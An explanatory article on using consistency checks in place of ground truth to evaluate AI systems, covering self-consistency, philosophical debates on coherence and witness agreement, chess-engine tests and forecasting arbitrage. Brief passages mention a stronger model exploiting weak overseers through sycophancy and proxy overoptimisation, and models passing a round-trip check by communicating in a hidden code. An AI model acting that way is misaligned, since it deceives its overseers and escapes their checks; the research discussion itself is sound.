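# Consistency as a substitute for ground truth in evaluating AI systems

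## What a consistency check is and why evaluators use one

A consistency check tests an AI system by comparing its outputs with one another, or with the input, instead of with the correct answer. Evaluators use these checks when they lack ground truth, meaning a correct answer that they know independently of the system under test. The systems are mostly language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Consistency checks take little effort and catch real mistakes, but they can miss a mistake that the system makes every time.

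A riddle that spread online in early 2026 shows the problem. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a test by the software company Opper, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Thirty-three models recommended walking all ten times, five recommended driving all ten times, and the other 15 gave mixed answers.

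*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how consistently a system succeeds or fails at a task. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the score is (2p − 1)². It equals 1 when every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 when half succeed. By this formula, the 33 models that never solved the riddle score 1, as do the five that always solved it, while GPT-5, which was right seven times in ten, scores 0.16.

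Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made the consistency score independent of accuracy, because an operator can plan more easily around a system that always fails at the same tasks than around one that fails at random. The score is misleading only when someone reads it as a sign that the answers are right.

A model can also be fully consistent under each of two prompts that lead it to different answers. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the riddle with the car wash 100 metres away. Without further instructions, the model recommended driving in none of 20 runs. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), added instructions to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering. These instructions produced the right answer in all 20 runs when used alone, but in none when placed inside a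 long prompt like those used in commercial products. An evaluator who measured only the consistency of the outcome would have found no difference between these two conditions.

Later models still fall for questions of this type. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that no one could carry out as stated, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best model avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. The researchers kept questions that models had failed, so this figure does not estimate how often models go wrong in everyday use.

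### Why the answer key is missing

The riddle is a good illustration because anyone can spot the mistake in it. But it isn't typical of the cases where evaluators need consistency checks, because in those nobody can tell that the answer is wrong just by looking at it.

Some tasks are too large or too hard for people to check. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports, for each law on a list, whether the company broke it. Each answer is only a yes or no, and confirming one could mean going through the records again. Researchers call the problem of supervising models on such tasks scalable oversight. Human judgments are an unreliable substitute for ground truth on these tasks, because a model that is better than its overseers can learn to exploit their errors. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*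 (2026) identifies sycophancy, where the model tells people what they want to hear, as one form of this exploitation.

In other cases more effort would not help. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of chess engines that play far better than any human. Anyone can see who won a game, but no human can say whether the engine judged a particular position correctly. A forecast can't be checked until the event happens. A prediction that a suspect will reoffend may never be checked, because if the judge keeps the suspect in jail, nobody finds out what the suspect would have done if released. Fluri and colleagues distinguish these cases from the more common one in which correct answers exist but are expensive to collect.

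Questions about what a model believes are harder still. Evaluating a lie detector requires examples that can be confidently labeled as honest or deceptive, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have them. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice may be acting on reflex, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. A model told to play a liar may just be playing the part. And a prompt meant to induce a lie may instead change what the model takes to be true, in which case its false statement is honest.

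Researchers might hope to settle such questions by looking inside the model. A language model computes in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every position in the text. Researchers often read activations with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from an activation, such as whether the answer the model just gave is correct. But a probe usually learns from labelled examples. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, could train probes to separate right answers from wrong ones because they used trivia and science questions with reference answers. There are no reference answers for a model's private suspicions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for putting activations into words, and acknowledges at the outset that nobody can check the wording directly, because nobody knows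 what the activation encodes.

Cost is another reason to use a consistency check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes human labels as expensive and machine-made ones as brittle. Even a finished answer key can be faulty. Rabanser and colleagues used two test sets, one of which simulates airline customer service. They dropped 24 of that set's 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. On the remaining 26, the systems' stated confidence matched their results noticeably better, because the errors had caused confident, correct work to be marked wrong.

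### Four kinds of check

The simplest check is possible because a language model can give different answers to the same question. In a process called sampling, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and software draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable piece. The other three checks compare different answers, different systems, or an original with its copy.

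- Repeated answers: an evaluator puts one question to one model fifteen times and counts how often the answers match.
- Logical relations between answers: a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.
- Agreement between different systems: two models answer the same exam question, and a mismatch marks the item as suspect.
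- Round trips: one model describes an activation in words, another rebuilds the activation from the words alone, and the evaluator measures how close the copy comes to the original.

A model's self-consistency is how often its repeated answers match. Tan and colleagues used this kind of check to define the failure that the riddle illustrates. They took the model's answer at temperature zero, then drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. If all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong, they counted a self-consistent error. Different models or judges can also agree on a wrong answer. A consistent error is the broader term for any wrong answer that recurs and so passes an agreement check.

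Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) warn in their review of the field, *Consistency in Language Models*, that a high temperature setting can create artificial disagreement by forcing a model into wordings it would normally avoid. An evaluator can instead leave the temperature unchanged and ask the question in several paraphrases.

The World Cup example comes from Fluri and colleagues, and similar rules are easy to come up with. For example, if a statement is true, its negation is false. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. A judgement of whether two sentences mean the same thing should not depend on their order. Anyone who can write the questions can turn each of these rules into a test, without knowing the subject.

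Unlike repetition, a comparison between systems adds a second source with a different history. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a model of the same size from another family was as good at exposing errors as a much stronger model. On open-ended trivia the stronger model did better, presumably because it had learned facts that the weaker one had not.

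### Contradiction and agreement

In all four kinds of check, a contradiction between two answers means that at least one of them is wrong, but both may be wrong even if they agree.

Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting out of its group. The figures cannot both be right, however the tournament goes, because a team must get out of its group to win. An evaluator can see this without having a view about football, but the contradiction does not show which figure is wrong.

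Raising the second figure to 60% would remove the contradiction without showing whether 50% was a sensible forecast. A model that gave all 48 teams this same pair of figures would pass the check every time. A further rule, that the chances of winning must add up to 100%, would catch it. But a model that gave each team a 1 in 48 chance of winning and a 32 in 48 chance of advancing (32 teams do) would satisfy both rules without using any information about the teams. Adding rules excludes some bad forecasts but cannot identify the good one.

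A failed consistency check proves that a model made an error only under certain conditions. The question must have a single right answer, since two different poems on one theme don't contradict each other. The rule being checked must also hold for the right answers, or a violation shows only that the evaluator chose a bad rule. Even then, if there are more than two options, two answers that disagree may both be wrong. And when one model describes an item and another recreates it from the description, either model may be at fault for a poor copy.

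A good copy of the activation is weaker evidence that the description is accurate than it seems. In the technical paper on Anthropic's method, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note that the score they optimise doesn't require the description to be readable, or even related in meaning to what the activation contains. Two models could in principle score well by communicating in a code.

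*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) gives the usual reason for treating agreement as evidence of correctness: a model that is unsure will give different answers on different samples, so an answer that recurs is probably not a guess. This is sensible as long as wrong answers vary. In the car wash riddle they mostly didn't, because the short distance led most models to the same wrong answer. Althoubi tested how often wrong answers match in two models that can work with or without a written chain of reasoning, comparing each model's two modes on five sets of questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning switched on. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so the net harm to majority voting was small. The more likely two wrong answers are to match, the less agreement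 should raise confidence, and that likelihood evidently varies even within one model.

### Finding errors, estimating confidence, training

Evaluators and developers put consistency to three different uses, and the asymmetry bears on each differently.

Finding errors is the most secure use of a consistency check. The evaluator searches for contradictions and reports any that appear. If the consistency rule is sound, every violation is a real mistake, and the evaluator doesn't need to assume anything about how errors are distributed. Finding no contradictions doesn't show that the system is correct, because the search may have missed some or the system may be consistently wrong.

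Using the same data to estimate confidence is more demanding, because it treats a high rate of agreement as a reason to trust an answer. Companies build systems on this basis, which may accept an answer when the samples agree and pass the question to another model or decline to answer when they do not. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, using 50 samples per question. Agreement was positively but weakly correlated with correctness for every model tested. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, instructed to reason step by step, the figure at the same threshold was 28%. These models are from 2025, and the figures will differ for newer ones. The same agreement rate can therefore correspond to different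 rates of correctness, and measuring the rate for a given model and type of question requires ground truth.

The third use is as a training target. Much of the later training of language models is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. In mathematics the reward can come from an answer key. Essays and advice have no answer key, so developers collect people's choices between pairs of outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people prefer. Its score then serves as the reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys methods that compute the reward from the model's own statistics, with no human label for the individual task. One statistic that could serve as the reward is how often an answer recurs among the model's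 samples.

Any such reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what developers want. If a reward model slightly overrates long answers, training will at first make answers better and longer, and later only longer. Overoptimisation means raising a proxy score past the point where what it stands for stops improving or gets worse. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* lists overoptimisation beside sycophancy as a way in which a strong model exploits a weak overseer, which in this case is also a model.

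Agreement is a proxy that is easy to over-optimize. A model that answers "walk" to every question is self-consistent, and training that rewards only agreement would not favor a well-informed model over it. Agreement may reflect knowledge in a model that has not been trained to agree with itself, but after such training, a high rate of agreement may mean only that the training worked.

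## How much agreement proves: witnesses, votes and shared errors

The idea that agreement can stand in for a check against the facts is much older than AI. In philosophy it appears as the coherence theory of justification, according to which people have good reason to believe something when it fits well with their other beliefs. Laurence BonJour defended the theory in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). Most of its modern supporters hold only that coherence is a sign of truth, not that it makes a belief true.

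Coherentism responds to a regress. Suppose Lucy believes that she will pass tomorrow's exam because she has prepared well. She needs a reason to believe that too, then a reason for that reason, and so on without end. One way to stop the regress is to hold that some beliefs, such as those about what one is seeing, need no support from other beliefs. BonJour instead denied that justification runs along a chain. On his view, a system of beliefs is justified as a whole by being coherent, and each belief is justified by belonging to the system. Erik Olsson, one of the theory's main critics, lists BonJour's criteria for coherence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. They include that the system contains no contradictions, that its beliefs support one another, and that it leaves few anomalies unexplained.

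A well-plotted novel can meet these criteria too. Coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a set of beliefs could be perfectly coherent without any contact with the world. Philosophers call this the isolation objection. A related objection is that for every coherent system there could be another, equally coherent, that contradicts it. Both objections apply to the World Cup forecaster that gives all 48 teams the same chances. Most coherence theorists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience, which BonJour called "cognitively spontaneous". Such beliefs resemble witness reports, and much of the later debate is about how much agreement among witnesses proves.

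### Two witnesses who agree

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic answer in 1946. He imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone is weak evidence, but their agreement is much easier to explain if the story is true. A false witness could have told any of a very large number of stories, so several false witnesses would tell the same one only by a remarkable coincidence. Lewis compared this to drawing the one white marble from a large lot several times in a row.

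A short calculation makes the argument precise. Suppose that two witnesses independently answer the same question, and each is right with probability p. There are k wrong answers, and a witness who errs is equally likely to give any of them. Both witnesses are right with probability p². Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², but then they agree only one time in k. So if they agree, the probability that their answer is right is

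p² / (p² + (1 − p)²/k).

If two independent witnesses are each right 40% of the time, the probability that an answer they agree on is correct depends on how many wrong answers are possible. On a yes-or-no question, it is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or about 0.31. With nine equally likely wrong answers, it is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04), or 0.80, because equally accurate witnesses are less likely to make the same mistake when there are more ways to be wrong. If a third such witness agrees, the probability rises to 0.96 with nine wrong answers but falls to 0.23 on the yes-or-no question.

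The formula assumes that errors spread evenly over the wrong answers. Trick questions violate this assumption because one wrong answer is especially tempting. Suppose each witness gives the right answer with probability 0.4, the tempting wrong answer with probability 0.5, and one of the other eight wrong answers with probability 0.1. An agreed answer is then right with probability 0.39, slightly less than the 0.4 for a single witness.

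Cournot's *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (1843, English translation 2019) contains an early calculation of how likely agreeing witnesses are to be right. Cournot assumed that the witnesses were honest and that the causes of error in one were completely independent of those in another. But he also listed causes of honest error, including prejudice, partisan feeling and a fondness for marvels, that threaten the assumption of independence, because two witnesses with the same prejudice may well make the same mistake.

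### Witnesses with no credibility of their own

Lewis and BonJour disagreed about whether agreement among witnesses is evidence when each witness's report, on its own, provides no evidence. Lewis thought it was not, but BonJour thought it was, as long as the reports were independent.

Michael Huemer in 1997, and Olsson more generally in 2002, proved Lewis right under the standard definition of independence. Suppose that each report on its own leaves the probability of a claim unchanged. Each witness must then be equally likely to make the report whether the claim is true or false. Suppose also that the witnesses are conditionally independent, meaning that one report doesn't change the probability of the other if we already know whether the claim is true. Then the two reports together are also equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so hearing both leaves its probability unchanged.

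The formula for two witnesses gives the same result. A witness who guesses among k + 1 answers is right with probability 1/(k + 1), and when two such witnesses agree, the probability that their answer is right is still 1/(k + 1). Agreement raises confidence only if the witnesses do better than guessing, and lowers it if they do worse. An accuracy of 0.4 is better than guessing among ten answers but worse than guessing between two, so in the cases above agreement helped with ten answers and hurt with two.

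Roche (2010), in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, reads BonJour more charitably, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Roche takes him to mean witnesses whose individual reports each make a claim 50% probable. With ten possible answers, such a witness is far better than a guesser, and by the formula two who agree are right nine times in ten. But such a witness already has credibility in Lewis's sense.

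Huemer has since withdrawn the 1997 objection. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of a 2011 paper, Huemer argues that conditional independence is too strict a requirement. He requires only that, once one witness has made a claim, the other is more likely to repeat the claim if it is true than if it is false. Huemer also redefines a worthless report as one that leaves the claim's probability unchanged when the other witness does not back it up. Under these definitions, agreement between worthless witnesses can raise the probability of a claim.

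However, under the new definitions, a single report again has some credibility. When only the first witness has spoken, the second may or may not back up the report. If the second does, the claim's probability rises, and otherwise it stays where it was. Averaged over both possibilities, the first report alone raises the probability a little, which is all Lewis required. Huemer still doesn't find the coherence theory plausible, but he no longer thinks that probability theory refutes it.

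### Majority votes

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about majority votes between two options. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, describe it as the first and simplest of a family of results about when groups judge well. If all voters are right with the same probability, that probability is above one half, and they err independently, then adding voters (two at a time, to avoid ties) makes the majority more likely to be right. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1.

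If three independent voters are each right with probability 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. With eleven such voters, this rises to 0.92. A unanimous verdict is stronger evidence than a bare majority. All three voters are wrong with probability only 0.027, so a unanimous verdict is right with probability 0.343 / 0.370, or 0.93. Voting lowers accuracy when each voter is wrong more often than right. If three voters are each right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability only 0.35, and larger groups do worse.

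Now suppose that half the time all three voters share one answer, perhaps because they read the same newspaper, and that this answer is right with probability 0.7. The other half of the time they vote independently as before. They are unanimous and right with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.343, or 0.52, and unanimous and wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.027, or 0.16. A unanimous verdict is therefore right 76% of the time, not much better than one voter. Yet these voters agree in 69% of cases, against 37% for the independent ones, so someone who saw only the agreement rates would put more trust in the group whose unanimous verdicts are less reliable.

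Adding voters does not solve the problem. If everyone shares one answer half the time, even an enormous group can be right at most 85% of the time, because the shared answer is wrong 30% of the time. Unanimity also becomes weaker evidence as the group grows. Ten independent voters would seldom all agree, so when ten of these voters do, they almost certainly shared an answer, and their unanimous answer has a 71% chance of being right.

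### Counting sources that share errors

The effective number of sources expresses this loss as a single figure. Suppose that n sources each estimate some quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, and that every pair of errors has the same correlation r, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the errors always move together. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error, a standard measure of its size, by n. With correlated errors, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single estimate. The average is therefore only as accurate as an average of

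n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. Nine sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 9/5, or 1.8. More sources of the same kind can never bring the figure above 1/r, which is 2 here. The 33 models that recommended walking to the car wash every time were likewise worth far fewer than 33 independent witnesses, though it would take measured error correlations between language models to say how many.

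A very large group can still reach the right answer when its members' errors are correlated. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that a suitable voting rule converges on the right answer as long as the average covariance between voters, an unscaled form of correlation, becomes small as the population becomes large. This condition could hold if people shared errors only within small circles of friends, but not if they all relied on one newspaper.

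The effective number describes the accuracy of an average, and it can mislead an evaluator who wants to know how far to trust a unanimous answer. In the example of the three voters, each is right 70% of the time and any two voters' results have a correlation of 0.5. A unanimous verdict could then be right anywhere from 72% to 87% of the time, depending on how often all three are wrong together.

### Whether more coherence means more truth

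Witnesses can also support one another without saying the same thing. For example, one says that John was at the scene of the robbery, another that he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and a third that he deposited a large sum at the bank the next day. Philosophers have proposed many measures of how coherent such a set of statements is. One measure, the relative overlap, is the probability that all the statements are true divided by the probability that at least one is. Another, by Tomoji Shogenji, is the probability that all are true divided by the product of their separate probabilities.

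Coherence theorists hope that, under the best measure of coherence, a more coherent set of claims is more likely to be true, other things being equal. Two results from the 2000s suggest that no measure meets this condition, even when the witnesses are independent and each has some credibility.

In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (2006), Bovens and Hartmann argue that four assumptions about coherence cannot all hold, a result they first published in a 2003 book. The assumptions are that coherence is a property of sets of statements of any size, that it depends only on the probabilities of the statements, that any two sets can be ranked by it, and that the more coherent of two sets is more likely to be true, other things being equal.

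Their argument uses the probability that every statement in a set is true once a witness has reported each one. Let x be the probability that a witness makes a report if it is false, divided by the probability that the witness makes it if it is true. A lower x means a more reliable witness. Let a₀ be the probability, before any reports, that all the statements are true, a₁ the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. For three statements, the probability that all are true after the reports is

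a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

Each false statement means one more witness made a mistake, which adds another factor of x. Bovens and Hartmann apply the formula to two sets of three statements, each set equally likely beforehand to be entirely true.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reports: all true | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Before the reports: one false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Before the reports: two false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
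| Before the reports: all false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| After reports from weak witnesses (x = 0.5): all true | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| After reports from good witnesses (x = 0.1): all true | 0.61 | 0.65 |

With reliable witnesses, the main danger is a single mistake. Set A is more exposed to that, so set B is more likely to be true. With less reliable witnesses, two mistakes at once are a real possibility, which lowers set B's probability enough to make set A the more likely one. But a set's coherence does not depend on who reports it. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent will therefore be less likely to be true at some level of reliability.

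Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler case. Two witnesses name the same suspect. Each is either completely reliable or picks at random, and nobody knows which. If each witness has a 50% chance of being reliable, Olsson's formula gives a probability of guilt of 0.93 with ten equally likely suspects and 0.89 with three. If that chance is only 10%, the figures are 0.33 and 0.47. A longer list of suspects makes the witnesses less likely to agree by chance, but it also makes each suspect less likely to be guilty to begin with. Which effect is larger depends on how likely the witnesses are to be reliable.

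A coherence measure doesn't take the witnesses' reliability into account. In Olsson's case it can depend only on the prior probability of the claim, which is one in ten for the list of ten suspects and one in three for the list of three. Olsson proves that every such measure either gives both cases the same value, which doesn't help us decide which verdict to trust more, or ranks them in an order that is wrong at some level of reliability. The relative overlap is 1 whenever witnesses agree completely, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases. Shogenji's measure is 10 for the longer list and 3 for the shorter one, which is the wrong order when the witnesses are unreliable.

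Both results are compatible with Lewis's claim that agreement between independent, somewhat credible witnesses raises the probability of what they say. The results show only that an evaluator comparing two sets of agreeing answers cannot tell from the answers' content alone which set deserves more trust.

### How defenders of coherence reply

Meijs and Douven (2006), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, offer several ways to avoid the Bovens–Hartmann result. One is to count two sets as equally coherent whenever the order of their likelihood flips. The flip is then not a counterexample, because neither set was supposed to be more likely true. Olsson accepts that this avoids the result, but objects that a measure that treats all cases of full agreement alike is of little use to a court, where witnesses often say the same thing but the strength of their evidence varies greatly. Meijs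 and Douven reply that people have no clear intuition about which of two full agreements is more coherent, so a measure need not distinguish them.

Philosophers also disagree about what "other things being equal" should cover. Bovens and Hartmann held fixed the reliability of the witnesses and the prior probability that all the statements are true. Meijs and Douven suggested fixing the reliability and the prior probability of each separate statement. They knew of no counterexample under this condition, but could not prove that none exists. The condition would rule out the comparison in Olsson's case, because the lists of ten and three suspects differ in the prior probability of the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that holding more and more things fixed may eventually make coherence a guide to truth by definition.

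Huemer also rejects the assumption that coherence depends only on the reports' content. A person's claim gains support when someone else independently makes the same claim, but not when the first person repeats it, although the content is the same in both cases. Likewise, fifteen matching answers from one language model and fifteen from different models are not equally good evidence, even if they read the same.

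Other philosophers accept the impossibility results but defend coherence as a rule of thumb. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computer simulations by Staffan Angere suggest that, for almost all the established measures, the more coherent of two sets of statements is usually the more probable. Stephan Hartmann, who co-authored the earlier impossibility result, now holds a similar view. In *Why Coherence Matters* (2023), he and Trpin propose a new measure that tracks truth better than its rivals, and argue that coherence is probably the best available guide when more direct evidence is lacking.

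How well the rule works depends on the kind of error. Trpin and Justin (2025), in *Coherence And Reflective Luck*, modelled agents that filter incoming evidence by its effect on the coherence of their beliefs. The filter protected the agents from random misinformation, although the outcome also depended on their initial beliefs. When the evidence was biased, the filter led them to dismiss corrections and become more entrenched in their false beliefs.

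## Testing chess engines, forecasters and philosophical judgement by contradiction

Contradictory answers prove that a system has made an error, and unlike evidence from agreement, this proof doesn't depend on how the system's mistakes are distributed. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues built a general testing method on this fact. The evaluator looks for a relation P between inputs that forces a relation Q between the correct answers, even if nobody knows those answers. If the inputs satisfy P and the outputs violate Q, at least one output is wrong. For example, if P is that one question is the negation of another, Q is that their probabilities add up to 1.

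Software engineers already used this idea, called metamorphic testing, to check whether logical relations hold across several runs of a program. Fluri and colleagues mostly chose rules that have no exceptions, accepting that their tests would miss some errors.

### Chess positions that must have equal value

Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman open-source chess engine, rates each position on a scale from −1 (the player to move will lose) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (the player to move will win). If a player in check has only one legal move, making it cannot change the expected result, so Leela should rate that player's prospects the same before and after the move.

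Fluri and colleagues used three other rules. If there are no pawns and castling is not possible, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the engine's rating of the position, because only pawn moves and castling depend on direction. Exchanging the White and Black set-ups should not change the rating either. Playing the engine's recommended move should leave the rating almost unchanged, because the rating already assumes best play.

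In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move was a blunder that gave White an opportunity for checkmate. Such failures were rare in random testing:

| Rule | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.1 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
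| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Exchanged set-ups | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

The rates depend heavily on how the evaluator searches for contradictions. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those that produce the largest contradictions. On rotated and reflected boards, it found differences above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of positions, against 0.05% for random search with the same engine settings. Letting Leela search eight times as much reduced the number of failures by a smaller factor, between 3 and 6.6.

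These rules cannot detect an error that is consistent with the symmetries of chess. An engine that overvalued knights equally for both players would pass the tests with rotated boards and exchanged set-ups, and one that rated every position 0 would pass all four tests.

### Early tests on forecasts and legal decisions

Fluri and colleagues tested the language models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 against similar rules, using questions about future events. The rules included the negation rule and the rule that rewording a question should not change the answer. Another was that some forecasts should move in only one direction over time. For example, the men's 100-metre world record cannot be slower in 2036 than in 2032. Finally, Bayes' rule requires that the probability of A given B, times the probability of B, equal the probability of B given A, times the probability of A. Both products are the probability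 that A and B both happen.

The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. GPT-4 strongly violated the negation rule in 10.9% of cases, the rewording rule in 12.5%, the rule about time in 16.0% and Bayes' rule in 58.8%. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse on every rule. The rates are not comparable across rules, because the score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between two products that should be equal, so any difference above 0.04 counts as strong.

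The researchers asked the same question several times and found that random variation explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test. They then told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell to 2.9%, but strong rewording violations rose to 17.3%, so reducing one kind of contradiction evidently did not make the forecasts more consistent in general.

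In a test of legal decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo was given data on 1,560 real suspects and asked whether to grant each one bail. It was also asked about ten altered versions of each suspect, with a criminal record that was clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. The rate may be low because each record contained only a few facts, and a simple rule applied uniformly will produce few contradictions even if the rule is bad.

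A second legal test used a classifier that predicts whether a case involves a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the classifier weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions and 7% of its "violation" predictions.

### Measuring a contradiction in money

Fluri and colleagues could not compare the severity of contradictions across rules because each rule had its own scale. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) solved this by measuring every violation as the profit a bettor could make from it.

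The question set includes whether the United States will pass a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028 (A), and whether Canada will implement a nationwide AI policy by then (B). Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.7, B a probability of 0.4, and A and B together a probability of 0.6. These forecasts contradict each other, because A and B together cannot be more likely than B alone. If the first two figures are right, the third must lie between 0.1 and 0.4.

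The probabilities can serve as prices for tickets that pay $1 if the event happens. A bettor buys a ticket on B for $0.40 and sells a ticket on both events happening for $0.60, which leaves $0.20. If both events happen, the bettor collects $1 and pays out $1. If only B happens, the bettor collects $1 and pays nothing, and if B doesn't happen, neither ticket pays. So the bettor gains at least $0.20 in every case. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and making a risk-free profit from inconsistent prices is called arbitrage.

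At fixed prices, the bettor could repeat these trades forever and make an infinite profit from any contradiction. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which trading moves the price. Moving the price of an event from p to q earns log(q/p) if the event happens and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The violation score is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee whatever happens. In the example, the best strategy is to leave the price of A alone and move the other two prices to 0.5:

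- If both events happen, the bettor earns log(0.5/0.4) + log(0.5/0.6), or about 0.04.
- If B doesn't happen, the two terms are log(0.5/0.6) and log(0.5/0.4), so the profit is the same.
- If B happens without A, the bettor earns 2 × log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.45.

The violation score is therefore 0.04. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the score is at least 0.01, which is roughly what a forecaster gets for giving an event 50% and its negation 60%. The measure penalises contradictions more heavily when a forecast is close to certainty. A forecaster who gives 89% and 1% scores almost 0.06, although those probabilities also add up to ten points away from 100%.

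### Do consistent forecasters turn out to be right?

To compare consistency with accuracy, Paleka and colleagues used questions that had already been resolved, but only after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

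Forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 were tested against ten rules. The table gives the correlation between violation scores and Brier scores for some of these rules. A positive figure means the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
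| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording makes no difference | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some of this correlation arises because stronger models are better at both tasks. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues also looked at the models' error rates on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. The arbitrage measure was only a little more informative than this ordinary exam. An alternative measure, based on how far the violations exceed what random sampling would produce, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The sample of forecasters was small, so these figures may not hold for later models.

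A larger test gave a similar result. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed 15 models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events on the next trading day. They computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee from all 14 answers, as a share of the amount staked. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for the return falling in each of two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 for it falling in either. Betting on this discrepancy guarantees a profit of about 1.1%.

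The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so consistency was a good guide to which model was more accurate, but the gaps in profit greatly overstated the gaps in accuracy. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes during training, which would affect their Brier scores.

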